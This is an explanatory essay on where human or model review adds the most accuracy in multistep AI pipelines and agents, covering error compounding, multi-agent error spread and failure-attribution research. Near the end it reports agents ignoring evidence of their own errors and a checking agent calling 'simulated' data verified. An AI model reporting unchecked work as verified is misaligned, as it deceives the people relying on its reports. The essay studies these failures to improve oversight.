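# Where human review adds the most accuracy in multistep AI work

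## What does it mean for a review to add accuracy?

Large language models now do a good deal of work that takes many steps. A model may read a stack of documents, extract facts, calculate with them, run searches or programs, and write up the result. It makes mistakes along the way, and a person can check the facts at the start, the calculations in the middle or the finished product. Few organisations have enough skilled people to check everything, so they have to choose what to check. Operations researchers faced the same choice on production lines decades ago. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* offered a method for deciding where to place inspections when inspectors make mistakes.

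Developers arrange multistep AI work as either a pipeline or an agent. In a pipeline, the developer fixes the sequence of stages in advance, and each stage works on the previous stage's output. In an agent, the model chooses its own next step, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and responds to the results. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, makes this distinction, using the word "workflow" for a pipeline, and describes how to build checks into both. A developer can put a programmed test between two steps of a pipeline, and an agent can pause at a checkpoint until a reviewer has looked at the work.

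Suppose an investment firm uses a multistep AI system to follow companies. A model extracts figures from each company's annual filings, computes how they changed, and writes a short report for an analyst. The extracted figures are raw outputs, meaning they come directly from the source material. The computed changes are intermediate steps, as are any plans, tool calls and drafts along the way. The report that reaches the analyst is the final conclusion. A stage is the work that leads to a raw output, an intermediate step or the final conclusion. A review is a check at the end of a stage by a reviewer that can correct the work or send it back. The reviewer may be a person or a critic, which is a second model that checks the first model's work for faults.

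Real agents make errors in all three places. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 failed runs by financial agents. One agent, asked about Walmart's business abroad, made an error in the raw outputs: it took figures from the wrong table and described an 8.9% drop in foreign income, which had really grown by 65.6%. Another made an error in an intermediate step. It had retrieved everything it needed on Caterpillar, but it divided one segment's revenue by the wrong total and got 19.1% instead of 17.5%. A third calculated that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fall beyond five years and called this the majority, an error that a reviewer can see without the filing.

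### From a noticed error to a better result

The accuracy that a single review adds is the increase in the share of correct final results, compared with having no review at that point. A review adds accuracy only if someone notices an error, someone fixes it, and the fix reaches the final result.

The catch rate is the share of errors at a stage that a reviewer notices. The repair rate is the share of those noticed errors that are fixed in the work that moves on. The two rates can differ widely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising teams of models on competition mathematics in *Precise but Uncoupled*. In a pipeline with a dedicated reviewer, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64% in an open group discussion. But the pipeline's useful warnings changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the discussion,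 and the pipeline solved fewer problems.

The accuracy a review adds also depends on the survival rate, the share of errors made at one stage that are still present in the final result. Catching an error adds accuracy only if the error would otherwise have survived. For example, an agent that reads thousands as millions during extraction may notice an absurd growth rate two steps later, then go back and correct the figure. A reviewer who caught the mistake at extraction would have saved the agent some work, but the analyst would have received a correct report anyway.

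Reviewers can also reduce accuracy. A false alarm, in which a reviewer marks correct work as wrong, is harmless if ignored but may introduce an error if somebody acts on it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 160 cases in which 15 correct claims became wrong when they were rewritten after a checking model rejected them.

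Put together:

added accuracy = (errors present × catch rate × repair rate × survival rate without review) − (correct items × share the reviewer spoils)

or, in symbols,

A = E × c × r × s − K × d

E is the number of errors present per 100 tasks, and c, r and s are the catch, repair and survival rates. K is the number of items per 100 that would have led to a correct result without the review, and d is the share of those whose results the review makes wrong. A is therefore in percentage points.

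The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes each task has at most one error, but if a task has two, fixing one still leaves the result wrong. It also assumes that whether a reviewer would catch an error is independent of whether the error would otherwise survive to the final result, which is probably untrue. The errors reviewers notice most easily are often glaring ones that a later step might have exposed anyway, in which case the formula overstates how much accuracy the review adds.

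Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted the answers that review corrected and spoiled across 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A model solved 52 problems and got 48 wrong. When it reviewed its own answers, it caught 41 of the 48 errors (85%) but corrected only nine. It also wrongly flagged 18 correct answers, keeping 15 and changing three to wrong ones, for a net gain of six correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family caught only 27 errors (56%), but its review led to 12 corrections and spoiled no correct answers. With 100 problems, chance could explain the six-point gain and the gap between the reviewers, but is unlikely to explain the twelve-point gain. Even so, a reviewer can catch many more errors yet add less accuracy.

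Comparing review with no review can also overstate the value of review. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy rose by 33.2 points. But Qwen3-8B working alone scored 6.4 points higher than the reviewed answers. The same doubt applies to human review. If the analyst has to reread the whole filing to check the extraction, the extraction may serve little purpose.

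### One hundred invented tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. The firm's system writes 100 reports. Twelve get an error in the raw outputs, six in the intermediate steps and four in the conclusion. No report has two errors, the system never corrects its own errors (so the survival rate is 100%), and every error a reviewer catches is fixed correctly. Without review, 78 reports are correct.

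A reviewer now compares the extracted figures with the filings and catches 75% of the errors in them. That saves 9 reports and brings the total to 87. What share of the errors would a reviewer have to catch at the other two points to save as many reports?

| Where the reviewer looks | Errors present | Catch rate needed to save 9 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 12 | 75% |
| Intermediate steps | 18 | 50% |
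| Final conclusion | 22 | 41% |

Errors accumulate from step to step, so a later reviewer has more to find. Someone who reads the final reports can find all 22 errors, and adds more accuracy than the earlier reviewer by catching more than 41% of them. Even a perfect reviewer of raw outputs could save at most 12 reports, because the other ten errors are introduced later.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms and spoil reports that would have been correct. One spoiled report is plausible for the person checking raw outputs, because comparing a figure with a table leaves little room for argument. Judging a finished report involves more opinion, so this example assumes the final reviewer spoils four. The early check then has a net gain of 8. A final reviewer with a 50% catch rate saves 11 reports and loses 4, for a net gain of 7. That reviewer was ahead of the early check before false alarms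 were counted, but is now behind. The catch rate needed to match the early check rises from 41% to about 55%.

Cost can turn the ranking round again. To compare stages fairly, divide the added accuracy by what the review costs. If checking the extracted figures takes 20 minutes per report, 100 reports take about 33 hours, or a little over four hours for each report gained. If reading the final report takes 10 minutes, the whole job takes about 17 hours, or 2.4 hours for each report gained. A firm that has only 17 hours to spend could check the raw outputs of half its reports and gain 4, or check every conclusion and gain 7. A firm with hours to spare would still prefer the early check, which gains more in total. (With several checks to place, the sums change once more, since each review alters what is left for the next.)

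The same division works for critics, whose cost is mostly computing. Model providers bill by the token, a short chunk of text. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review took about 25,600 tokens per extra correct answer, and review by a model from another family took about 23,700. A third, much weaker reviewer doubled token use and changed no answers.

### Why the arithmetic does not settle it

The example's result depends on the catch rates, which were made up. The formula doesn't determine them. An early reviewer has fewer errors to find but can often see them more easily, with the extracted figure and the filing side by side on the screen. By the time the wrong Walmart figure reaches a finished report, it can be harder to spot because it is part of a plausible sentence about falling foreign income.

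A single catch rate for the final reviewer also hides this difference. Ignoring false alarms, a reviewer who reads the finished reports without opening the filings might catch 20% of the raw-output errors, half of the errors in intermediate steps and three of the four faulty conclusions. That makes 8.4 reports out of 22, or 38%, just short of what the early check saves. If the reviewer also had the filings and caught 40% of the raw-output errors, the total would be 10.8, more than the early check saves. Which check saves more therefore depends on the catch rate for raw-output errors, and algebra can't determine that rate.

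A later review sometimes gives the clearer view. In *The Critical Horizon*, a mathematical treatment of inspection in factories and AI reasoning, Emadi (2026) points out that some components can be tested only after assembly, and that a proof step can look irregular alone but be valid in context. Likewise, a figure for fiscal 2024 may match the filing exactly and still be wrong because the question was about 2025. A reviewer who sees only the number and the table will approve it.

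Reaching 41% takes effort. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after planting 26 wrong ratings among the real ones. The reviewers noticed 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound ratings. Rating videos is very different from reading company reports, so these rates give only a rough sense of scale, but with them a final reviewer in the invented example would catch 9.7 errors and raise 7.8 false alarms. If every caught error were corrected and every false alarm made a sound report wrong, the net gain would be under two reports. In the experiment, reviewers revised their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI rating was planted and 17% where it was sound.

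Comparing how much accuracy review adds at each stage requires measuring the share of errors reviewers catch there and knowing something about how errors spread from one step to the next.

### Time saved and harm prevented

People often defend a review for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, most commonly that it saves time. If a reviewer catches a wrong figure straight after extraction, the model does not have to redo the calculations and rewrite the text. If a final reviewer would certainly have caught the same error, the early check adds no accuracy, but it may still be worth doing for the hours it saves. Time saved in drafting should also be counted separately from accuracy. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on professional financial tasks, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 drafted complete financial models about 20 times faster than human analysts, but the drafts fell short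 of professional standards. The time saved has to offset the hours someone then spends correcting the drafts.

Harm needs its own column as well, because wrong results are not equally bad. Port inspectors have long dealt with this. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (2015) gives the expected cost of misjudging a container as

C = π × PFA × c_FA + (1 − π) × PFR × c_FR

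where π is the share of bad containers, PFA is the chance of passing a bad one, PFR is the chance of rejecting a good one, and the two c terms are what each mistake costs. Missing a bomb and delaying a shipment of shoes get different prices.

For the 100 reports, the early check beat the final reviewer 8 to 7 on accuracy alone, but weighting errors by harm can reverse that result. If a faulty conclusion, the kind that leads the analyst to sell the wrong shares, does five times as much harm as any other wrong report, the early check still prevents a net 8 units of harm. The final reviewer, who catches half of every kind of error, prevents 6 units from the raw outputs, 3 from the intermediate steps and 10 from the conclusions, then loses 4 to false alarms, for a net of 15.

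The gap between accuracy and harm grows when an agent acts instead of writing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and should choose which ones to review based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A checkpoint before an agent sends a payment might stop one transfer in a thousand. That would add little accuracy, but most firms would still want the checkpoint, though they would not want one before every click. The same document reports that several AI companies worry about approval fatigue, in which people who see too many confirmation prompts start to approve them without reading. In the formula, this means c falls as the number of reviews rises.

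## How do errors compound over many steps?

Each of the hundred invented reports contained at most one error. But an agent that takes hundreds of steps can make an error at each one, so the number of errors for a reviewer to find depends on the length of the work as well as the quality of the model.

The simplest estimate assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that one step's success has no bearing on the next, and that a single error ruins the result. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

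P = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) calculates that even four tool calls, at 90% each, would all succeed only about 66% of the time.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon length H as the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

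H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish.

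A reviewer who catches and repairs half the errors at every step halves the error rate and doubles the length of task that can be completed at a given success rate. In the 100-step task at 99% accuracy per step, this raises success from 37% to 61%. A final reviewer who finds and fixes half the failed runs raises it further, to 68%. The step-by-step reviewer does worse because failed runs contain about 1.6 errors on average, and every error in a run has to be caught for the run to succeed. To match the final reviewer, the step-by-step reviewer would have to catch about 62% of errors.

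False alarms compound too. If the step-by-step reviewer also spoils one correct step in 200, the error rate climbs back to almost 1% per step and the whole gain disappears. Checking every step therefore pays only if a step is a good deal easier to judge than a finished result. (It often is, and putting a failed run right at the end may mean doing it all again.)

### Accuracy can fall as the work goes on

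Sinha and colleagues offered the formula as a rough guide, then tested whether accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. If the error rate were constant, that result would require accuracy of about 95% per step, well below the model's accuracy at the start.

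The decline could occur because models handle longer text less well, or because mistakes already in the text lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting the record of earlier turns to include errors at a rate they chose, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect when the record had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

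The effect persisted in larger models, but not in models that reason before they answer. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Where self-conditioning occurs, an early correction adds more accuracy than the formula gives, because it also makes later steps more accurate. Replacing a wrong figure probably works better than adding a note further down, which leaves the error in the text the model works from. The extra benefit of correcting early is likely to be smaller with current reasoning models, though adding up numbers is a narrow test of that.

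Long tasks also produce kinds of error that are rare in short ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), either by adding steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models, success fell sharply as tasks grew. Faulty planning and memory lapses, such as forgetting a condition set at the start, became the main causes of failure. A model labeled these causes, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a pilot set of 40 runs.

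The number of steps alone did not predict where agents failed. A robot agent could move one object reliably but fail completely when the task needed three moves in sequence, while web agents handled similar numbers of steps. An error rate measured on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on long ones, and is usually too low.

### Errors cluster, and some disappear

Other departures from the simple model make long work more reliable than p^n suggests. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a small number of tokens decide whether a long answer is right. The studies they draw on find that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. Grammar and the nearby words largely settle the rest. Their model gives the two groups separate error rates:

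P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the remaining n − k tokens.

Concentrating errors on a few key tokens makes a long answer more likely to be entirely correct only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The answer is entirely correct 37% of the time. If the same expected number of errors falls on 50 key tokens, at 2% each, the answer is correct 36% of the time. At 2,000 tokens, an answer with the uniform error rate is correct only 14% of the time. If the number of key tokens grows with the square root of the length, there are about 71 of them and the answer is correct 24% of the time. If there are still 50, it is correct 36% of the time.

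Arbuzov and colleagues treat all these growth patterns as possible, but they based their argument on other people's findings and did not fit it to data. Their argument seems most plausible for long prose about a few facts. When an agent's task keeps presenting new decisions, each decision adds new key tokens.

After a wrong key token, the later text also tends to stay consistent with the mistake, so the result is fluent but wrong, and errors cluster in the same runs. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors. If an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% chance of error.

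*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into repeated failures and rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear link to how full the model's context was. Chen and colleagues conclude that treating errors as independent and compounding at each step is a useful baseline, but that nobody has confirmed it as a law. If most runs either go well or collapse, the average error rate is a poor guide to any single run, and a reviewer may gain more by finding the collapsed runs than by spreading attention evenly.

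Agents also undo some of their own errors, which breaks the assumption that one mistake ruins the result. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps and, once wrong, has a 10% chance at each step of getting back on course. If e is the first rate and r the second, the share of agents on course settles at

r / (r + e)

which is 91% here. After 100 steps the agent is right about 91% of the time, compared with 37% if it never recovered. This is the arithmetic behind a low survival rate. It does not cover an email already sent or a mistake on the last step, where the agent has no chance to recover.

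### How long agents now work reliably

Published success rates for long tasks quickly become outdated, as these results from 2025 already have. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% success, which corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities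 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but most people expect a reliable model to succeed more often than that. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. The actual relation between task length and success is less regular. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30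 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Benchmarks may also overstate how long agents can work unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but the kind of work also matters. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Agents have improved most where a program can check the result, which leaves human reviewers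 with more of the work that is hard to check.

### How errors spread between agents

Developers often divide long work among several agents, and the arrangement affects how many errors reach the result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theorem for n agents that each do a separate part of a task and fail with probability p, where one uncorrected failure ruins the whole task. Without checks, the chance that the task fails can be as high as n × p. A coordinator that detects a share d of the errors and has them fixed cuts each agent's contribution to that risk from p to p × (1 − d). With ten agents that each fail 5% of the time, the task fails 40% of the time without checks and 12% of the time with a coordinator that catches 75% of the errors.

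*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and could not communicate, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator cross-checked the agents' work before combining it.

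| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column uses the tokens in each trace to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the rise in wrong answers. For finished tasks, Kim and colleagues put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* mentions the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but those figures cannot measure the same amplification as the theorem, which limits it to the number of agents. The teams in the main comparison had at most four. Once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, the trace measure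 had no significant link with success by itself, but it did in combination with single-agent accuracy. The better a single agent did on a task, the more strongly high amplification was linked to lower team success.

Teams with a coordinator solved about nine percentage points more of their tasks than independent agents did, but they only matched a single agent and took almost four times as many turns. The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, a coordinated team solved 63% of tasks and a single agent 35%. On a planning game in which each move depended on the one before, the team solved 28% and the single agent 57%. The models date from 2025, so the comparisons are more useful now than the success rates.

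Where an error enters a team of AI agents can matter more than how many agents there are. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same questions with and without a planted error, using three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents. A factual error in the material that all the agents read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, while one in a single agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The size of the drop also depended on how the agents were connected. With Qwen2.5-14B and an error in the shared material, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a loop with feedback.

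Yu and colleagues then built a model of how the errors travel. For each agent they estimated two sets of coefficients, A and M:

change in input = A × changes arriving from the source and from earlier agents

change in output = M × change in input

The model predicts how far the final answer will change by multiplying these effects along each path through the team and adding the results. For instance, if three agents in a row each pass on 60% of a distortion, 22% reaches the end. If the first agent also reports directly to the third, that shorter path adds another 36%. The predicted and measured rankings of conditions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that ignored the connections between agents. The model predicts how much the content changes, not the chance of a wrong answer.

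In a further experiment, the researchers disabled some agents' normal functions, which left accuracy at about 17%. They then restored the original instructions of a single agent. They chose it by measuring each agent's decline in performance and subtracting the part that earlier agents explained, so that errors passed down from those agents would not count against it. This raised accuracy to about 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. The team was weak to begin with and the faults were artificial, but the result supports fixing an error at its source rather than where its effects look worst.

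### A million steps without an error

Checking every step has worked very well on one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Under the simple model, the chance of success at 99.9% accuracy per move is effectively zero.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

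P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance that all s steps come out right is

P(task) = P(step)^s

The lead required to win grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per vote, a 90% chance of finishing requires a lead of two votes for 100 steps, three for 10,000 and four for a million. Each hundredfold increase in length adds one vote per step. In the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini made an error on roughly one move in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

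Voting can only do this when p is above 50%. Below that, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. It also depends on small steps, because the votes have to match exactly. If an agent makes m moves before each vote, the cost rises roughly in proportion to

1 / p^(m − 1)

At 99% accuracy per move, voting on 100 moves at a time takes about 2.7 times as much compute as voting on each move, and voting on 1,000 at a time takes about 23,000 times as much. This is because two long answers very rarely agree on every move. It fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that majority voting on answers covering many steps at once only slightly lengthened the tasks their models could manage.

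Each step must also make sense on its own. In the puzzle, the next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, and with the strategy fixed, only one move is right. The system can therefore settle each step before starting the next. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan. It did not show that models could devise one this way, or that most valuable work divides so neatly.

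The votes' errors also have to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues found some moves on which the first two votes were both wrong far more often than chance would explain. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, since both were signs of confused reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The main difference between a vote and a check is that a vote compares answers with each other, whereas a reviewer can compare them with the source. If several copies of a model read a figure from the right table, a vote will probably correct an occasional misread digit. If they all receive last year's table, they will agree on the wrong figure. A question such as whether a company's prospects have improved may have no single answer for the copies to match.

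Some steps need neither a vote nor a reviewer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and ordinary code can also take over parts of more practical tasks. Narasimhan tested this with older open models on 20 questions about the structure of computer programs. Qwen 2.5 72B got the right result 25% of the time as an agent that chose its own tools, 43% when it wrote a database query directly, and 58% when it only filled in a fixed form that ordinary code turned into a query. The study was small and graded the agent's written answers differently from the queries, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the code that builds the query needs checking only once, whereas a model could make a new mistake each time it builds one.

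## Where do errors enter, and how long can they still be caught?

A check is most useful at a point where many errors have already entered the work and a reviewer can still see them. Researchers look for where errors enter by tracing failed runs back to the step that went wrong. To learn how quickly errors become harder to catch, they plant wrong figures at the start of a pipeline and follow them to the end.

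### Finding the step that went wrong

Who&When, the best-known collection of failed runs, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures by teams of agents that tried to answer real-world questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest takes 130 steps.

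Three experts marked one decisive step in each run, the step whose correction would have averted the failure. Write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. Now take a failed run, and imagine that the agent had acted correctly at step t and that every later step had followed correctly from there. The error at t is decisive if this turns Z from 1 to 0. When several errors qualify, the earliest counts:

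t* = min { t : Z(run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0 }

A reviewer who caught and fixed the error at t* would have saved the run if the agent made no new mistakes afterwards. The experts judged this from the traces, without rerunning the agents. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Models did badly at the same task in 2025. GPT-4o named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time when it saw a whole trace at once. It found the decisive step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but that method was right just 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

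The best methods now do much better on the shorter runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods, including language models acting as judges, on the 126 runs by algorithm-built teams. The most accurate method identified the decisive step in 45% of them.

How a model searches for an error can matter more than which model is used. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 runs. The three models found the decisive step 15% to 18% of the time when given the whole trace in a single prompt. They found it 49% to 53% of the time when they first mapped which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traced suspicious results back along those links.

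One run shows why the links help. An agent correctly retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared it with a second ranking but left out the film in tenth place, and at step 19 the team answered that the two lists shared five films instead of six. The answer looked reasonable, so a reviewer could catch the error only by comparing step 16 with step 12.

Without such links, a reviewer is likely to pick a step after the one where the error began. A slightly wrong search term may go unnoticed, while the error messages and retries that follow are easy to see. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. A person who skims a trace for signs of trouble probably also picks a step that comes too late.

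Reviewers also stop too soon. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 at naming the kind of error that came first. Asking the model to reconsider raised its score only to 0.48, but telling it to look for evidence it had not yet read raised the score to 0.61. On short logs, where the model had already read nearly everything, further prompting often made it change a right answer to a wrong one.

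Errors in long runs are hard to locate, even for people. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students labelled failed runs that averaged 156 steps. In the 1,140 runs that passed a final check by experts, the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best automated method found the exact step 24% of the time. But when two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

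Some of that disagreement is about what to count. If an agent never takes a required action, the decisive step could be the point where it should have acted or the point where it gave up. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy rose to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another once it had the labeling convention. Always naming the last step scored even higher on both sets. Low scores on these tests therefore do not mean that models miss the error itself that often.

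Planted errors are easier to locate than natural ones. To build Who&When Pro, a later collection of 12,326 runs described in *ReCast* (2026), researchers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. On 300 of these, the three models tested by Deng and colleagues found the exact step about 70% of the time from a single prompt. The runs are also shorter, averaging under eight steps, which explains some of the difference. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a predictor that never compares steps can match or beat GPT-4.1 on such benchmarks, so planted errors may often stand out on their own.

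### Ninety-five failed runs

The decisive step can come later than the first error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the origin of each failure, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, Claude recorded where the error entered, when the run produced the faulty result, and whether anything in the trace contradicted the error before then.

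Errors usually entered early in the Who&When runs. The median origin was 18% of the way through a run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. Most runs were short, so the median distance in steps was only 5.5. The origin Claude identified matched the step experts had marked as decisive in 40 runs and came before it in 37. In most of those 37, a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it.

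The choice of check depends on the kind of error. In 42% of runs, an agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In 26% it made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up, and in 11% it misread or left out something it had seen. A reviewer who compares extracted facts with their sources could catch many of the fabrications and misreadings, but few of the wrong decisions. In another 13 runs the fault was there before the work began, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the question, so the team could answer the wrong question even if all its facts were correct.

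In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs and ignored it in 60 (88%). In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

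An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and they soon got stuck again. In the formula for added accuracy, the catch rate was low and the repair rate was close to zero.

These numbers come only from failed runs, so they are weak evidence of how agents usually behave. When an agent noticed contrary evidence and corrected itself, the run had a good chance of succeeding, which would have kept it out of the sample. The sample therefore lacks almost all the errors that agents repaired before finishing, and the 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general. The systems are also old. The teams in the 126 shorter runs used a GPT-4o model from August 2024.

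Claude's annotations are another weak point because no person has checked them. The error origins Claude marked fell within one step of the experts' decisive steps in 59% of the Who&When runs, which is fair agreement given that the two definitions differ. The experts' labels are also flawed, as Wang and colleagues found with a plain text search. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a model provider's content filter blocked the agent in charge and ended the work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a run of this kind in which the supposed mistake was a harmless web search.

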